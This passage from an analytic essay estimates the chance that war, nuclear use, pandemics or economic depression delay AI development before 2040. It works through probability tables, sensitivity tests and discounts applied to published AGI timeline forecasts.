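The 30 percent estimate for a great-power war is lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 75 percent because it counts wars with as few as 1,000 battle deaths. If half of such wars cut off chips from Taiwan or South Korea, and half of those cutoffs cause a three-year delay, the chance of a delay is 25 percent. If a tenth of the wars without a cutoff also cause one, the chance rises to 30 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 25 percent chance that the war in Ukraine would derail AI if it spread to NATO. An estimate for a war over Taiwan alone should be at least 50 percent.

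The estimated chance of a halt after such a war stays at the historical 8 percent. The concentration of chip factories is a reason to raise it and the survival of existing data centers is a reason to lower it, but there is no good evidence about which matters more. A halt would also require five years without any improvement in the best AI systems.

A limited nuclear attack would probably interrupt AI development only if it started a wider war or a financial panic, unless it hit Taiwan or a major technology center. The estimated chance that a nuclear catastrophe would halt AI development is based on an assumed chance of 60 percent if the catastrophe involves the AI industry's main countries and 10 percent if it doesn't. The range is wide because little is known about recovery from such a war.

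A severe pandemic would leave the factories intact, and AI researchers can do much of their work from home. The 1918 influenza had no lasting effect on American patenting, and COVID-19 delayed AI by months at most. The 15 percent estimate allows for long closures at a few factories that the whole industry depends on. It is about half the 28 percent that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures imply, partly because they expected AI to arrive near the end of their period, when even a short delay could matter.

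One of the essay's readers suggested that perhaps one financial crisis in ten would substantially derail AI, because past crises had not visibly slowed the growth of AI models or the improvement of chess programs. This record is only partly reassuring, because those models were cheap compared with today's. The central estimate for a depression lies between that reader's 10 percent and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 50 percent. It should be higher if AI companies depend on borrowed money when the depression begins, and lower if governments have already committed to paying for their data centers.

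## Combining the events and fitting the result to an AI forecast

The central estimates for the period before 2040 are 15 percent for a great-power war, 7 percent for nuclear use, 6 percent for a severe pandemic and 8 percent for a global depression. Together they imply about a 29 percent chance of at least one of these events, and about an 8 percent chance of one that delays AI by three years or more. How much of that 8 percent applies to a particular forecast depends mostly on the forecast's date for the arrival of AI. For the earliest current forecasts, it is less than 1 percent.

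### The chance of at least one event

If the four events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is the product of the chances that each one doesn't. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (0.85 × 0.93 × 0.94 × 0.92) = 31.6%

Nuclear catastrophe has no factor of its own here, because every nuclear catastrophe is also a nuclear use.

The chance of at least one of the four events must be between 15 and 36 percent, however closely they are linked. It would be 15 percent, the chance of a great-power war, the most likely of the four, if the other three happened only in futures that also had such a war. If no two of the events ever happened in the same future, it would be the sum of their chances, 36 percent.

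The chance of an interruption is probably a little below the figure that assumes these events are independent, because some of them tend to occur together. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near* describes a war over Taiwan as the most likely trigger for fighting between China and the United States. Such a war could include nuclear use and cause a global depression, in which case adding the separate probabilities would count it three times.

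One way to avoid this is to put all disasters in a single list. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* does so with wars, forced labor, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and leaves out genocides because war death tolls often include them already. A single list works for counting deaths, but a pandemic and a war that killed the same number of people would affect chip factories very differently. For an AI forecast, it is better to keep the events separate and sort possible futures into scenarios that can't overlap.

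### A table without double counting

Each possible future counts only under the most destructive scenario it fits, so a future with both a great-power war and a pandemic counts once, as a war.

The rule needs one new assumption, the share of nuclear use that would happen in a great-power war. A reasonable figure is 60 percent, for limited uses and catastrophes alike. The rest would come from wars such as one between India and Pakistan. The central estimates then divide as follows:

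- Nuclear catastrophe keeps its full 2 percent, of which 1.2 points fall in a great-power war and 0.8 outside one.
- Great-power war without a nuclear catastrophe gets 15 − 1.2 = 13.8 percent.
- Nuclear use outside a great-power war has a chance of 0.40 × 7 = 2.8 percent. Subtracting the 0.8 points of catastrophe leaves 2 percent for limited use.
- Those three scenarios add up to 17.8 percent. A severe pandemic with none of them gets 6 percent of the remaining 82.2, or 4.9 percent.
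- A global depression with none of the other events gets 8 percent of what is left after that, or 6.2 percent.

The estimate for depressions already excludes those that a war or pandemic would cause, so it needs no further correction.

The next table shows the probability of each scenario multiplied by the chance that it would delay AI development by at least three years and, separately, by the chance that it would halt development for at least five.

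| Scenario | Chance before 2040 | Chance of a three-year delay | Contribution | Chance of a five-year halt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 2.0% | 65% | 1.3% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Great-power war, no nuclear catastrophe | 13.8% | 30% | 4.1% | 8% | 1.1% |
| Limited nuclear use outside such a war | 2.0% | 5% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Severe pandemic, none of the above | 4.9% | 15% | 0.7% | 4% | 0.2% |
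| Global depression, none of the above | 6.2% | 25% | 1.5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| None of these | 71.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 100% | | 7.8% | | 2.4% |

The delay column adds up to 7.8 percent before rounding. More than half of the risk of delay comes from great-power wars without a nuclear catastrophe. Nuclear catastrophe is 2 percent likely but accounts for a third of the risk of a halt.

The table counts a future with two disasters as no worse for AI than one with only the first. This is slightly too optimistic, but it makes little difference because two disasters are unlikely to occur together. For example, the chance of both a great-power war and a severe pandemic is about 0.9 percent if they are independent.

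Repeating the calculation with all the low figures, and then with all the high ones, gives these results:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single chance (lower limit) | 5% | 15% | 23% |
| At least one event, overlap removed | 10% | 29% | 47% |
| At least one event, if independent | 11% | 32% | 52% |
| Sum of the chances (upper limit) | 12% | 36% | 66% |
| Delay of at least three years | 1.1% | 7.8% | 22.5% |
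| Halt of at least five years | 0.3% | 2.4% | 10.3% |

Removing the overlap lowers the central figure by less than 3 points, so whether wars and pandemics are independent matters far less than the inputs do.

The table excludes pandemics on the scale of COVID-19. Adding them would raise the chance of at least one event from 29 to about 43 percent, but the chance of a three-year delay by only about 0.3 points, because so few of them would hold AI back that long. The 25 percent estimate for such a pandemic is in line with forecasters' expectations. Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a natural pandemic with about a million deaths or more at 22 percent over ten years, which is 28 percent over 13 years.

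### Which input matters most

We can see which estimate most deserves further work by moving each one from its low to its high value while holding the others at their central values.

| Input changed | From | To | Chance of a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a great-power war on AI | 10% | 50% | 5.1–10.6% |
| Chance of a great-power war | 5% | 23% | 5.1–10.0% |
| Effect of a global depression | 10% | 50% | 6.9–9.4% |
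| Chance of a global depression | 3% | 15% | 6.9–9.2% |
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe | 0.6% | 5% | 7.2–9.2% |
| Effect of a severe pandemic | 5% | 30% | 7.3–8.6% |
| Chance of a severe pandemic | 2% | 13% | 7.4–8.6% |
| Effect of a nuclear catastrophe | 40% | 90% | 7.3–8.3% |
| Chance of any nuclear use | 2% | 15% | 7.8–7.9% |

The result depends slightly more on how a great-power war would affect AI development than on how likely such a war is. Historians and statisticians have written far more about the likelihood, but the estimate of the effect would probably take much less work to improve, for instance by finding out how long chipmakers elsewhere would need to replace Taiwan's output. Changing the chance of nuclear use alone barely changes the result, because this test holds the chance of a nuclear catastrophe fixed and limited nuclear use would rarely delay AI.

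Changing both war inputs together moves the result between 4 and 14 percent. This range is more useful than 1 to 23 percent, which requires every input to be wrong in the same direction. The wider range is still possible, because someone who underestimates the chance of war may also underestimate the damage.

The largest gap in the calculation is a war over Taiwan that doesn't involve the United States. It wouldn't count as a great-power war but could still cut off the supply of chips. The 2023 forecasts imply a 43 percent chance of a deadly clash over Taiwan before 2040 and a 44 percent chance that such a clash would draw in the United States. That leaves 0.43 × 0.56, or 24 percent, for a clash without American forces. If a fifth of those clashes delayed AI by three years, they would contribute nearly 5 points, more than any scenario in the table. The main estimate excludes them because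 the 24 percent is weak evidence, based on old crowd forecasts with a threshold of only 100 deaths. Including them would raise the total from 8 percent to about 12 percent.

### Whether AI progress makes these events likelier

AI progress could itself raise the chance of war or of an engineered pandemic. The clearest evidence that experts expect something like this is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts for the chance, in each of two scenarios, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans in mental and physical work.

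| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 5 percent for 2050 does not belong in the risk of derailment, because in the rapid world AI has already reached human level by 2030 and a catastrophe in the 2040s would come too late to delay it. Only the 1 percent by 2030 could fall before that point, and some of it would surely fall afterward. The 10 percent chance that 36 forecasters gave on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III* does not belong either, because it concerns the years after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people in most mental work).

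One of Samotsvety's forecasters kept the two kinds of world apart in a way that others can copy. The forecast, reported in *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, concerns mass violence with around a million deaths or more within ten years. The forecaster gave superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, a 40 percent chance of arriving in that time. With it, the chance of mass violence was about 60 percent because of "destabilization", and without it about 25 percent, most of which was a war between China and Taiwan. The total is

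0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 25% = 39%

This counts the effect of AI once. Raising the 39 percent because AI might destabilize the world would count that effect twice. Even without that increase, 39 percent is too high for a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because some of the violence in the first group of futures would happen after it arrives.

The central figure for great-power war could be raised to account for this feedback, because it comes from a historical record with no advanced AI in it. The same increase isn't warranted for the Metaculus forecast of a world war, because its forecasters already had advanced AI in mind.

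A simple way to add the effect is to raise the yearly risk of war for the last few years before AI arrives. A 15 percent chance of a great-power war over 13 years is a rate of 1.25 percent a year. If that rate doubles for three years, the chance of such a war before 2040 rises to 1 − exp(−(0.0125 × 13 + 0.0125 × 3)), or 18 percent, and the chance of a three-year AI delay rises from 7.8 to 8.7 percent. Raising the chance of a severe pandemic from 6 to 8 percent, to allow for AI that helps people make viruses, adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of that delay.

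Rapid progress also leaves less time for a derailing event, so it can make a delay less likely even if it makes the world more dangerous. If the yearly risk of such an event doubles but AI arrives after 3.5 years instead of 13, the chance of one occurring before AI arrives falls from 7.8 to 4.3 percent.

### Counting only the years before AI arrives

Only events that come before AI can delay it, and people often expect both in the same few years. Aylward and colleagues, for example, list a shooting war over Taiwan and AI that matches human abilities among the developments their respondents foresaw by 2036.

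Let h be the yearly rate of events that would derail AI development, and t the number of years from the start of 2027 to the date when AI would otherwise arrive. The chance that a derailing event comes first is

**1 − exp(−ht)**

At a round rate of 1 percent a year, this chance is 3 percent for arrival in mid-2030, 12 percent for the start of 2040 and 21 percent for mid-2050. The central estimate, a 7.8 percent chance of a three-year delay over 13 years, gives a lower rate of −ln(1 − 0.078)/13, or about 0.63 percent a year. The next table also uses the lower and higher rates that result from changing both war inputs.

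| AI would otherwise arrive | Years from 2027 | h = 0.34% | h = 0.63% | h = 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Mid-2030 | 3.5 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Start of 2040 | 13 | 4.3% | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Mid-2050 | 23.5 | 7.7% | 13.7% | 24.5% |

The figures for 2050 assume that the same yearly risk continues for another decade.

Forecasters don't know t, so they have to average the formula over all the dates they think possible. Using the median date alone gives too low an answer if the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to arrival in mid-2027, in mid-2029, at the start of 2034 and at the start of 2047. With h at 0.63 percent, the chances that a derailing event comes first are 0.3, 1.6, 4.3 and 11.8 percent, and their average is 4.5 percent. The median date is around the end of 2031, and using it alone would give about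 3 percent.

The formula gives the chance that a delay of at least three years begins before AI arrives. Whether that delay makes a dated forecast fail depends on how long before the forecast's deadline AI would have arrived without it.

### What the current forecasts predict

The best-known forecasts differ in the kind of AI they describe, as well as in their dates.

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates had become only slightly earlier by August.

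The November update was a much bigger change. METR, an independent AI safety research organization, had spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI to develop new AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a *superhuman AI researcher* would likely arrive in 2027. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

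They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors. The evidence also comes from a single company, and some of their simpler methods gave dates as late as mid-2028. But even if their forecast is a year or two too early, the risk of war, pandemic or depression before the AI arrives would be about 1 or 2 percent. Their assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" matters more. The heads of several leading AI companies supported a voluntary slowdown in 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A blocked release wouldn't necessarily slow research, but for a forecast of 2027, a deliberate slowdown is probably a bigger risk than a disaster.

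In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The criteria, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, include passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the system. The median was April 2030 in an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and October 2032 in July 2026. Changes of opinion therefore moved the date about two years later and then about two years earlier, far more than any allowance for war or pandemics would.

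The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system on sale must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25 percent chance after 2065.

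That median excludes the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. With that chance included, the probability of AGI reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.80 × 62.5 is 50. Linear interpolation between the published dates for 50 and 75 percent puts this at about 2057.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, but these results are a reason to suspect that the panel's date is too late. If so, the associated risk of derailment is also too high.

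### When to discount a forecast

This table shows the risk of a derailing event before each forecast's median date, at a rate of 0.63 percent a year, and whether the published forecast leaves that risk out.

| Forecast | What arrives | Median | Chance of a derailing event first | Should a reader discount it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Under 1% | Too small to matter |
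| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | 1% and 2% | Only if the model has no allowance for interruptions |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI system | November 2030 | 2% | No |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | 9% | Yes, if the usual condition applied |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 | 14% | No |

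The Metaculus question is about when someone will announce such a system, whatever happens in the meantime, so its median should already allow for war. In early 2025, its forecasters gave a 1.7 percent chance that no such system would appear before 2200. The Forecasting Research Institute's date also includes delays from wars and depressions. It is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it excludes only the futures in which AGI doesn't, some because of a catastrophe.

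The AI Impacts survey is the clearest candidate for a discount, since its forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2042 almost certainly assumes no major disruption. If the possible arrival dates are spread evenly over the 16 years from 2027 to 2042, the average chance that a derailing event comes first is 4.9 percent. That lowers the 50 percent to 0.50 × 0.951, or 47.6 percent. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast rose by about 2 points a year between its 10 and 50 percent dates. At that pace, regaining the lost 2.4 points would take a little over a year, so the 50 percent date moves from 2042 to about 2043.

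Even that correction is probably too large, because it assumes that any delay pushes AI's arrival past 2042. AI due in 2032 could be delayed by three years, or even nine, and still arrive by then. With the higher rate of 1.2 percent a year, the same method gives 45.5 percent and moves the date by a little over two years.

### Common errors

Most mistakes in this kind of calculation leave a recognizable mark on the result. The figures below are the central ones.

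| Error | How it shows in the result |
|---|---|
| Adding the chances of overlapping events | The chance of at least one event is 36% instead of 29% |
| Assuming that every event derails AI | The chance of a three-year delay is 29% instead of 8% |
| Combining the chance of a mild event with the effect of a severe one | COVID-scale pandemics contribute 25% × 15%, or 3.8 points, instead of about 0.3 |
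| Adding halts to delays | The total is 10.2% instead of 7.8%, although a five-year halt is also a delay of at least three years |
| Applying the risk for all 13 years to an early forecast | A forecast for 2027 loses 8% of its probability instead of less than 1% |
| Using only the median arrival date | The risk is too low for a forecast with a long tail, 3% instead of 4.5% in the example above |
| Counting disasters that AI causes after it arrives | The risk rises as the forecast date gets earlier, even with no added danger before arrival |
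| Discounting a forecast that already includes disasters | The date moves later although the forecaster has left nothing out |
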